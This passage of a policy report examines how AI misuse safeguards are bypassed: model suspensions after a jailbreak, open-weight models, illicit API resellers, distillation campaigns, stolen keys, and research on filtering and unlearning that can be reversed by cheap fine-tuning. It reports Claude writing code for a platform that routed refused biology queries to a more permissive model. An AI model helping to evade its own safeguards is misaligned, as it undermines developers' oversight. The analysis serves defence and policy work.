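This argument can be put as a simple inequality. Let *q* be the chance that a bypass gives attackers a serious new ability, *H* the harm they would then do each day, and *C* the daily cost of the suspension to legitimate users. Suspending the model is worthwhile as long as

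*qH* > *C*

If the harm would be 2 billion dollars a day and the suspension costs 20 million (both figures are invented), a 1% chance of that harm is enough to justify the suspension. On 12 June a careful official might well have put the chance higher. Officials also asked for a voluntary withdrawal before issuing the order, and the order led to a tighter classifier and firmer commitments on testing.

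By the same inequality, the order seems to have lasted too long. The estimate of *q* should have dropped once the government confirmed that weaker models gave the same answers. Anthropic made that claim on the first day, and checking it should have taken days at most, but the controls on Fable lasted 18 days. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were insisting on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Reddie considers that standard unattainable and possibly incompatible with useful frontier models.

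The government also applied its standard to only one company. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which the research organisation FAR.AI published in late July, reported that Fable 5, by then with its new classifier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held up against attack. Testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under 300 dollars each. The June order did not apply to the developers of those two models.

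The ban may also have discouraged reporting. Amazon's researchers did what safety testers should do, and their company's partner lost its best product as a result. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that employees joked about having "snitched". If a minor finding can get a model taken off the market, companies will have a reason not to report such findings, and developers will fix fewer of them.

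On the public evidence, the order is defensible as a pause of a few days while officials checked the report, but hard to defend for the two weeks after that. Secret intelligence about Chinese access to Mythos could change this judgement, but the government could have dealt with that problem more narrowly by asking Anthropic to cut off particular customers. According to a source close to Anthropic, the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm at the government's request some weeks earlier.

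### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary route

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the government had requested the limit after seeing what the models could do. The request came from two White House offices, according to Quartz (2026), and the first group had 20 partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer.

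No reported bypass had prompted this restriction. OpenAI had also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three models, was below the critical level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. The limits did less damage than the recall of Fable because no customer relied on the models yet. OpenAI still objected to making such a process permanent because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. After tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the company announced a general release for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

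The White House disputed that the government had cleared the release, saying in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "No such permission is required or granted." This is legally correct, because the executive order Trump signed on 2 June bars mandatory licensing of AI models and makes pre-release testing voluntary. But within days of the June directive, Kahn (2026) had argued in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* that the United States now had a licensing regime it did not want to admit to. Kessler's July testimony supports him. When asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary route.

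## How the capability spreads around the safeguards

The controls on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026 covered only models that American companies run on their own servers. A user who can't get an answer from such a model can download a different one, buy access from a reseller or use an approved customer's credentials. A rival developer can give its own model part of the same ability by training it on the hosted model's answers.

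### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work and count on continued access. But people can use a downloaded model, like a portable ultrasound scanner, out of inspectors' sight, and the developer's classifiers and account bans don't reach it. Users can often easily reverse its refusal training, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The developer cannot recall downloaded copies if it later regrets the release.

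Some safeguards are also weak before anyone tries to remove them. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of 10 tasks that involved building an exploit with no stated malicious purpose. The model answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. CAISI left the model's refusal training in place, so a user who removed it could obtain more than these results show.

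Running such a model costs little. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost 6.12 dollars per task at list prices, compared with 15.17 dollars for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost 0.28 dollars, compared with 12.50 dollars for Opus 4.5, also at list prices. AISI's own computing costs may have differed. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the fixes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly 1,000 dollars per exploit.

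According to the latest estimates, the best open-weight models are four months behind the best closed ones overall and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The table also includes an estimate by Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder.

| Estimate | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | About 6 |
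| The Decoder, 2026 | Cybersecurity | 5.7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 |

Evaluators get these numbers by finding the earlier closed model that an open model matches, then counting the months between the two releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated break-in at a company, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

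AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed. Epoch AI's October figure is higher than AISI's lower estimate, but this doesn't show that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations used different tests and different leading open models.

The method has biases in both directions. *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score has often had some luck, and that testers usually run more closed models than open ones, which can exaggerate the closed models' lead. In the other direction, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores.

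The table has no separate estimate for biology. CAISI's biology test measured whether GLM-5.2 answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct.

### How long a safeguard can matter

When an open-weight model matches a closed one at some dangerous task, a person refused by the closed model can use the open one instead. The lag therefore sets a rough limit on how long the closed model's safeguard can prevent that particular misuse. Let *H* be the harm per month if nobody restricted the ability, *s* the share of it that the safeguard prevents, and *L* the lag in months. The harm prevented is

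*sHL*

With a safeguard that stops 90% of the harm and a lag of six months, this comes to 5.4*H*. Improving the safeguard to 95% raises it to 5.7*H*, while lengthening the lag by one month instead raises it to 6.3*H*. In this example, the extra month adds three times as much as halving the share of harm that gets through.

The safeguard still stops some casual misuse after an open model catches up, because some people will lack the skill or hardware to run the open model. By then, the developer will also usually have released a stronger model with new abilities that need safeguards. But for each ability, the safeguard mostly gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. AISI describes the lag as defenders' preparation time.

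The lag measured today also does not show how long open models will take to match Mythos Preview, because GLM-5.3 matched closed models from early 2026, before Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity scores. If open models stay six to seven months behind that trend, they will reach Mythos Preview's level 13 or 14 months after its introduction, in May or June 2027. They would reach it earlier if open developers sped up, for instance by training on the answers of closed models.

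A joint test by the American and British institutes in July 2026 also suggests that the gap is wider for the hardest tasks. They gave Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 41 known flaws to exploit. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, making the target run any code the attacker chooses. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Epoch AI got its Firefox result three months later with a newer open model, so the July result is already a poor guide to what open models can do.

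### Resale of access

Some people want the closed model itself. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and OpenAI's service is unavailable in China, Russia and Iran. Resellers open accounts where the service is available and pass their customers' requests through those accounts. They also sell to people who lack an accepted payment method or want a lower price.

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It attributed the rise to attackers combining freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). (An API lets one program send requests to another.) The NCSC did not say how many attackers used resellers and how many used open models. It saw attackers exploiting old kinds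 of weakness faster and more cheaply, but no new kinds, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of this exploitation.

The customers of unofficial resellers are often ordinary researchers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked at the code behind papers accepted at two AI conferences in 2024. Of 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 had used at least one unofficial reseller. They then traced the resellers' addresses through other published code and found 17 such services in 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where access is restricted. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the study came out.

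Buyers do not always get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 models sold by three of the services and compared each model's characteristic response patterns with those of the real one, and 11 did not match. On a test of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. The resold models' scores for giving harmful answers ranged from slightly below the official model's to nearly twice as high.

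In a later study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found similar results for newer models. They tested 20 intermediaries that sell GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten that undercut the official price gave answers measurably different from the official model's, as did two of the ten that did not. With so few services, a gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time even if price made no difference. Five services reported using between 4,200 and 60,000 more units of text than the official service did for the same request, and at least one charged for them. Wu and colleagues do not accuse any seller of fraud, because an intermediary may have added its own instructions to the request. They chose services that accept credit cards or PayPal and have English websites, so their sample probably leaves out much of the illicit trade.

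These findings help explain how a reseller can charge less than the developer. It can supply a cheaper model under the name of an expensive one, or bill for more text than the customer sent. According to Anthropic, resellers also pay for accounts with stolen cards or use stolen keys, and some record their customers' conversations and sell them. Substitution can reduce the risk of misuse, since an attacker who buys access to a strong model may unknowingly get a weak one.

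Account bans do not seem to hurt resellers much. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each account that Anthropic closed. The company's September cases include a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some at military institutions, in countries where Claude is not on sale. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. Anthropic investigated, banned the platform's accounts and had partners take down the network behind it, but the operator was back within days.

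Another reseller had more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. In about an hour, one of them used Opus 5 to draft an application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed this because the proposal was explicitly about weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. If the customer had applied in person, Anthropic could have taken the laboratory's identity into account, but because the customer used a reseller, Anthropic saw only an account with a random email address.

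### Distillation

Companies routinely distil their own models, training smaller, cheaper versions on the answers of larger ones. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges. In September it named seven companies and gave totals for five of them.

| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
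|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
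| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

The later campaigns add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February total, though part of the increase may come from better detection. One campaign, which Anthropic attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, accounts for four-fifths of it. Anthropic says this campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The operators made Claude write out its reasoning as well as its answers, and used the records to train several versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. When Anthropic banned a first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators moved their traffic to a second group.

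They could afford to lose accounts. In the February campaigns, each account carried about 670 exchanges on average, so if a fraudulent account costs 5 dollars to set up (an assumed figure), losing it adds less than a cent to the cost of each exchange. The exchanges themselves are the larger expense. At an assumed 5 cents each, Alibaba's would have cost about 7.5 million dollars, or less if the accounts were paid for with stolen cards.

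Anthropic reports that over ten days Moonshot forwarded to Claude almost 300,000 requests from customers who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, showed them Claude's answers, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with some of its users. Moonshot therefore gave its customers the abilities of a model that Anthropic does not offer in their country, and sent their private data to Anthropic.

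CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* covers the September accusations without a response from the companies. In the same week, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, accused Chinese AI companies of "systematic" illegal distillation. The agencies' accusation supports the general charge, but the figures for each company are Anthropic's own. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long argued for chip export controls, which it says the campaigns help to justify. Its stated evidence for the February campaigns is fairly specific, including technical data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and other companies had seen the same activity. Fortune (2026) presented the February accusations as part of a dispute over where standard industry practice begins, though the use of false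 accounts is easier to condemn than the training method itself.

Anthropic says its own research found that filtering a model's dangerous answers does not keep dangerous abilities from passing to a student model. A model trained on a stronger model's reasoning became better at biology and hacking even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, and the stronger model's safeguards did not carry over. This is plausible, since Opus 5 became good at finding software flaws without specific training. If it is right, a rival can acquire some hacking skill from millions of harmless answers about programming that there would be no reason for a classifier to block.

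A filter can still slow distillation from the model it protects. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's answers to hacking problems. Anthropic reports that the safeguards spoiled so many of the results that Zhipu gave up and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, because it judged their safeguards weaker. GLM-5.3 later led the open-weight models in cybersecurity, but nobody has measured how much distillation contributed to that lead. Zhipu also deliberately trained the model on security problems, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It might have caught up without Claude's help, though perhaps later.

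Anthropic has responded by making Claude's answers less useful for training. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full version, and since version 5.1 new API customers cannot change the earlier parts of a conversation that contains such reasoning. The company can also require users to verify their identity when an account shows signs of resale. These measures also affect honest customers, such as developers who want to read the full reasoning to find out why the model made a mistake.

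### Unauthorised access to restricted models

A restricted model such as Mythos has few customers, and Anthropic knows who they are, so a reseller cannot open another thousand accounts. Someone who wants Mythos has to either persuade an approved organisation to share it or steal that organisation's credentials. States and well-organised criminals are the most likely to try, because they have the resources and would gain most from abilities that no public model offers.

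There is little public evidence of how often this happens. As of August 2026, Anthropic had found no one using Mythos for malicious hacking or trying to distil it. US officials suspected in June that a group linked to China had gained access, but they have not published their evidence. Anthropic and the officials could both be sincere, because an intruder using an approved customer's credentials looks like that customer.

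Each additional customer raises the risk of a leak. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1% chance per year of letting its access fall into the wrong hands. With ten organisations, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10%. With 150, roughly the number that had the early version of Mythos, it is about 78% (1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰). The 1% is invented, but AI keys have been stolen and misused in cases that didn't involve Mythos. Criminals spent three weeks using a key stolen from a company, and CyberScoop mentions a lone activist who used stolen keys in attacks on European political parties.

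Privacy agreements make leaks harder to find. The life scientists' platform continued to access Claude through business partners whose agreements kept Anthropic from storing their traffic. Some approved users of Mythos have the same kind of agreement.

Anthropic can cancel a stolen key, but a thief who copied the weights would have the model permanently and could remove its safeguards, as with an open-weight model. The lag for that ability would then be zero for the thief, and for everyone else if the thief published the weights.

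### Pressure on the developers

Customers go elsewhere when a model refuses their requests, and some sellers compete by avoiding refusals. The operator of the life scientists' platform described academic researchers as customers sensitive to Claude's blocks, so the platform used a competitor's more permissive model for questions that Claude would refuse. Before each update, an automatic test checked that such questions did not reach Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this system because the operator presented the work as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

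Users also move to weaker models from the same company. In another of Anthropic's cases, a researcher outside the United States worked on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on stronger models block such work, so the researcher spent several weeks using Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's least capable models. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mainly clerical help. The safeguard did not stop the project, but it limited the harm because the best substitute within reach was much worse.

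Honest users also have reason to complain, and developers have loosened safeguards that hindered them. Anthropic relaxed Fable's biology rules in August 2026 and its rules on source-code searches in September. When it made the second change, Anthropic also knew that other models could find the flaws in Amazon's report, and a block achieves less when a substitute is available.

Company safety policies have made this reasoning explicit. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous abilities, in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards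 more protective than the other developer's.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar provision. If a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", reasoning that it would then add little to the risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government for regulation. The policy's February 2026 rewrite separated the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry.

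The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard burdens honest users every day but becomes less useful once the same answer is available elsewhere. A company that kept its strict rules would lose customers to a laxer one without making anyone safer. The argument against them is that they let the least careful developer set the standard for the rest. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than that developer is meant to prevent this, but it does little if that developer has released an open-weight model. Anyone can remove such a model's safeguards, so almost any filter on a closed model would count as more protective.

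The clauses also depend on a company's judgement that a rival's model is comparable. The difference between four months and seven matters here. A company under commercial pressure could cite a benchmark on which an open model has caught up, even if that model fails at longer attacks, as GLM-5.2 did in AISI's simulation. An outside body such as AISI or CAISI would be a better judge, because it has no product to sell.

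Competition has not always led to looser rules. Anthropic strengthened its classifiers against distillation when it launched Fable 5, and it kept Mythos off general sale despite the lost revenue. Zhipu's retreat from Fable also shows that strict safeguards can protect a company's commercial lead, so the company has a selfish reason to keep them.

Even a developer of open-weight models has delayed releasing one. In August 2026 Z.ai warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay gave defenders two more weeks, about 7% of a lag of six to seven months, but users could remove the strengthened controls once they had the weights.

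## Removing the capability from the model

If a model lacks a dangerous skill, users who download it can't unlock the skill by removing safeguards, and a jailbreak can't elicit it. Developers can try to produce such a model in four main ways: deleting dangerous documents from the training data, hiding single words within documents, steering the dangerous knowledge into a part of the model that they later delete, or erasing the knowledge from the finished model.

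Most published experiments use a harmless stand-in for the dangerous subject, such as medicine or general biology. The models researchers can afford to train from scratch are too weak to do anything dangerous, so they would have little real weapons knowledge to remove.

### Filtering documents

Data filtering removes material on a dangerous subject before pretraining, the first stage of training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, give the most detailed public account of such a filter. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) and tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons. Their filter has three steps:

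1. A language model read 24,453 documents on sensitive biology and listed their characteristic terms. The final list had about 6,000 terms, according to a summary by the research group behind much of the work, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*.
2. A program searched more than 400 million documents for these terms. It passed any document that contained fewer than two of them, which was about 92% of the total.
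3. A small classifier, which the team had trained on 198,184 labelled examples, read the remaining documents and decided which to remove.

The filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, because most documents needed only a simple word search. The strictest version skipped the third step and removed everything the word search had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training data and 9.36% of those in a final phase that used more specialised material. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase only and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

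O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on questions about sensitive biology. When the test measured the probability a model assigned to each answer, without listing the alternatives in the prompt, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and common sense did not noticeably fall.

Anthropic's own experiment had a weaker result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's accuracy on related multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, and random guessing would score 25%. The filter therefore removed a third of what the model knew beyond guesswork:

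(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Scores on other subjects did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points better than guessing, so the experiment provides little evidence about a model that knows the subject well.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter must either discard a whole article because of one bad passage or keep the passage because the rest is harmless. Even short passages can teach a model something, as when OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. In models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, they tried to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology.

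To label the tokens, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They chose 600 features related to medicine and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered a phrase like "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Running the autoencoder on all the training data would have taken too much computation, so they used its labels to train a smaller classifier to do the filtering.

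Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of withholding the marked tokens. One left them in the text but did not train the model to predict them, and the other replaced them with a blank placeholder. With placeholders, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with a 7,000th of the computing. Filtering out whole documents reduced performance only to that of a model trained with about a 30th. The placeholder model scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than normal on biology, and no worse in more distant subjects.

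The factor of 7,000 compares two ways of training a model from scratch. Someone who downloads the filtered model can train it further on only the missing subject, which takes far less work.

### Confining the knowledge to parameters that can be deleted

Knowledge localization lets the model train on the dangerous text but controls where it stores what it learns. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject, and treated each piece of training text according to its label:

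- Text on the unwanted subject changes only the reserved weights.
- Text that is clearly on other subjects passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- Text with no clear label can change all the weights.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues tested this method on English Wikipedia with a 254-million-parameter model, using biology as the unwanted subject. At any given level of general ability, the model contained less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data. But reaching that level took about 5 to 6% more computation than ordinary training.

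Localization works better than filtering when the labels miss some of the text to be removed. In a second experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, and deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. From those 144 million unlabelled tokens, the weights not reserved for Spanish learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of that number. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights too.

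Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, called GRAM, adds a separate removable module for each one. They gave a model of 800 million parameters modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language. They measured what remained after deleting a module with a compute ratio:

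compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well / training the ordinary model received

A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing, and 0.6 means the model does as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. When only half the training text had labels, deleting a module lowered the ratio for that subject to 0.60, while filtering lowered it only to 0.85. Even 0.60 is far from zero, probably because much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper is general knowledge of English and of how scientists write.

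In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM closely matched filtering. The gap between models with and without the removed subject widened with model size.

### Unlearning after training

Unlearning modifies a finished model, so it costs much less than a new training run. One widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model further so that text on the unwanted subject produces random internal activity, while activity on other text stays about the same. Another method, circuit breaking, pushes the activity caused by harmful text away from its original pattern. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking did about as well as filtering if nobody altered the model.

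These methods seem to disrupt access to the knowledge without erasing it. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. The examples don't have to be about the forbidden subject. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models gained no knowledge of the forbidden subject.

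In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved unlearning into pretraining. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them as negative examples. After every 50 normal training steps, the model took one step that made it worse at predicting these examples. A 1.03-billion-parameter model trained this way had to be trained on 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million for a model with filtering alone. That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain the model.

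### The cost of restoring the ability

The table compares how much further training it took to undo each kind of measure.

| Experiment | Largest model tested | Subject removed | Unlearning after training | Measures during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters | Biology | 13 million tokens | Filtering: 85–92 million; localization: 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Medicine | 0.15 million tokens, on top of filtering | Document filtering: 0.10 million; token filtering: 0.23 million; filtering with negative examples: 2.09 million |
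| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Used as the baseline | Document filtering: 1.5 times the baseline; token filtering: 13 times |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Sensitive biology | Several hundred steps or fewer, in earlier studies | Still resistant after up to 10,000 steps (305 million tokens) |

Measures taken during pretraining generally last longer, but how much longer varies widely between experiments. Rathi and Radford found token filtering almost nine times as durable as document filtering, while Glarou and Jaggi, using a smaller model and different filter settings, found it only about twice as durable. All of these models are much smaller than frontier models.

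Ten thousand steps also cost less than the number suggests. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that one such attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip, or roughly 50 dollars. O'Brien and colleagues agree that someone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands, and expect suitable training text to be the real obstacle. The total cost of restoring an ability is

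*R* = *D* + *F*

where *D* is the cost of obtaining the data and *F* the cost of the fine-tuning. The research dataset behind the attack, together with its test questions and two companion sets, cost more than 200,000 dollars to create. On those figures, *D* could be thousands of times *F*. But this probably overstates the protection, because the filter removed text from a public collection, and a well-organised group could collect similar text again.

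Filtering a model's training data offers little protection if the removed data are freely available, even if the filter works well. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models, with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on data filtered to exclude viral proteins. The broadest filter removed 4.8% of the data. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. By this measure, the filter had little effect on predictions for other proteins, and its effect on viral proteins increased with model size.

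The removal was also cheap to undo. Public databases hold the missing sequences, so *D* is close to zero. Restoring the largest model's performance on viral proteins cost at most 79 dollars in computing. At the same prices, restoring the 650-million-parameter model's performance on proteins from especially dangerous pathogens cost only 4 to 6 dollars. The cost rose with model size, so a much larger model could be harder to restore. In Glarou and Jaggi's language models, filtering alone showed no such trend, though their negative examples became more effective as the models grew.

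### How the ability returns without further training

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts that information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about sensitive biology, each with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use them, but no defence they tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

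O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document can also read it, so the model adds little. This argument is good for a single fact but weaker for an AI agent that can search hundreds of papers, compare their methods and explain the result to someone who would not have understood the papers.

A capable model may also work out what the filter removed. Scientists originally derived dangerous knowledge from more general biology and chemistry, and a model that reasons well could repeat some of those steps. Preventing this would mean removing much of the general science too. The filtering experiments do not test this, since their models were too weak to do such reasoning. But Anthropic's Mythos-class models succeeded at a virology task they had not trained for, which suggests that stronger models might be able to do some of this reasoning.

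Filtering can also fail because the labels are imperfect. According to Shilov and colleagues, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous. A more selective filter would keep more of the harmless text in the training data but also let more of the dangerous text through. Developers also can't easily know in advance which filter will work. Chen and colleagues' most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a set of written rules. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained with no filter.

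Filtering also works better for knowledge than for behaviour. Earlier researchers removed insulting and other harmful text from training data, and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because a laboratory method is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never reads them will not know it. A model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with a crime, from almost any large collection of human writing, because neither requires special facts. A model may even need examples of bad behaviour to recognise and refuse it.

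### Why biology and cybersecurity differ

Some dangerous biology depends on facts discovered by experiment, such as which mutations helped a particular virus spread between mammals. A model cannot easily deduce these facts, and they appear mainly in a small specialised literature, so they are a good target for filtering from training data. Even here, though, dangerous knowledge is hard to separate from useful knowledge, because vaccine researchers need many of the same facts.

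A software flaw is usually a mistake in code that the attacker can give to the model. Finding it requires working out what the code does and where that differs from what the programmer intended, which programmers also do whenever they fix a bug. Removing every article about hacking from the training data could leave this skill intact, and a filter that did remove it would ruin the model for programming. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of an ability useful for both legitimate work and cyberattacks.

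Claude Opus 5, which was not trained on cybersecurity tasks, nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. The later, more specialised steps of an attack may therefore be easier to separate from ordinary programming.

GRAM's result for cybersecurity does not contradict this. Roland and colleagues took the text for that module from research papers, then measured how well the model predicted similar papers after they deleted the module. They did not test whether the model could still find a flaw in a program. They acknowledge that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible for any method to separate them cleanly. A designer would face the same problem in building a scanner that hid the genitals but still had to show the thigh bone beside them.

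### One version for the public and one for vetted users

Localization can give a developer two models from one training run. The full model goes to vetted users, and the public gets a copy without the module. With filtering, each version needs its own training run. Each of GRAM's four modules can be on or off, which gives 16 combinations. A virology laboratory, for example, could have the virology module without the cybersecurity module.

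Because Fable and Mythos share weights, a jailbreak of Fable can expose abilities meant for Mythos's customers. A jailbreak of a model without its virology module would expose only what the remaining weights can do. A developer could also publish the reduced model's weights, which it could not safely do with a model that relies on classifiers. But the full version would need the same vetting and security as Mythos.

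Output safeguards are easier to correct than deleted modules. Anthropic relaxed Fable's biology classifier within months of launch, but a developer that misplaces a module's boundary may have to wait for the next training run to move it. A classifier can also consider what the user is asking for. Deleting a module affects a student's question about how vaccines work as much as a request for help with a weapon, to the extent that both depend on the same knowledge.

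A developer can also make two versions by training a general model on filtered data, then training an add-on for each sensitive subject. In Roland and colleagues' tests, this worked about as well as GRAM with one add-on active, but performance fell when they combined several. O'Brien and colleagues suggest pairing a filtered model with a database of sensitive documents that only trusted users can access. The model's ability to use retrieved information would then be an advantage, as long as the developer controls which documents it can retrieve.

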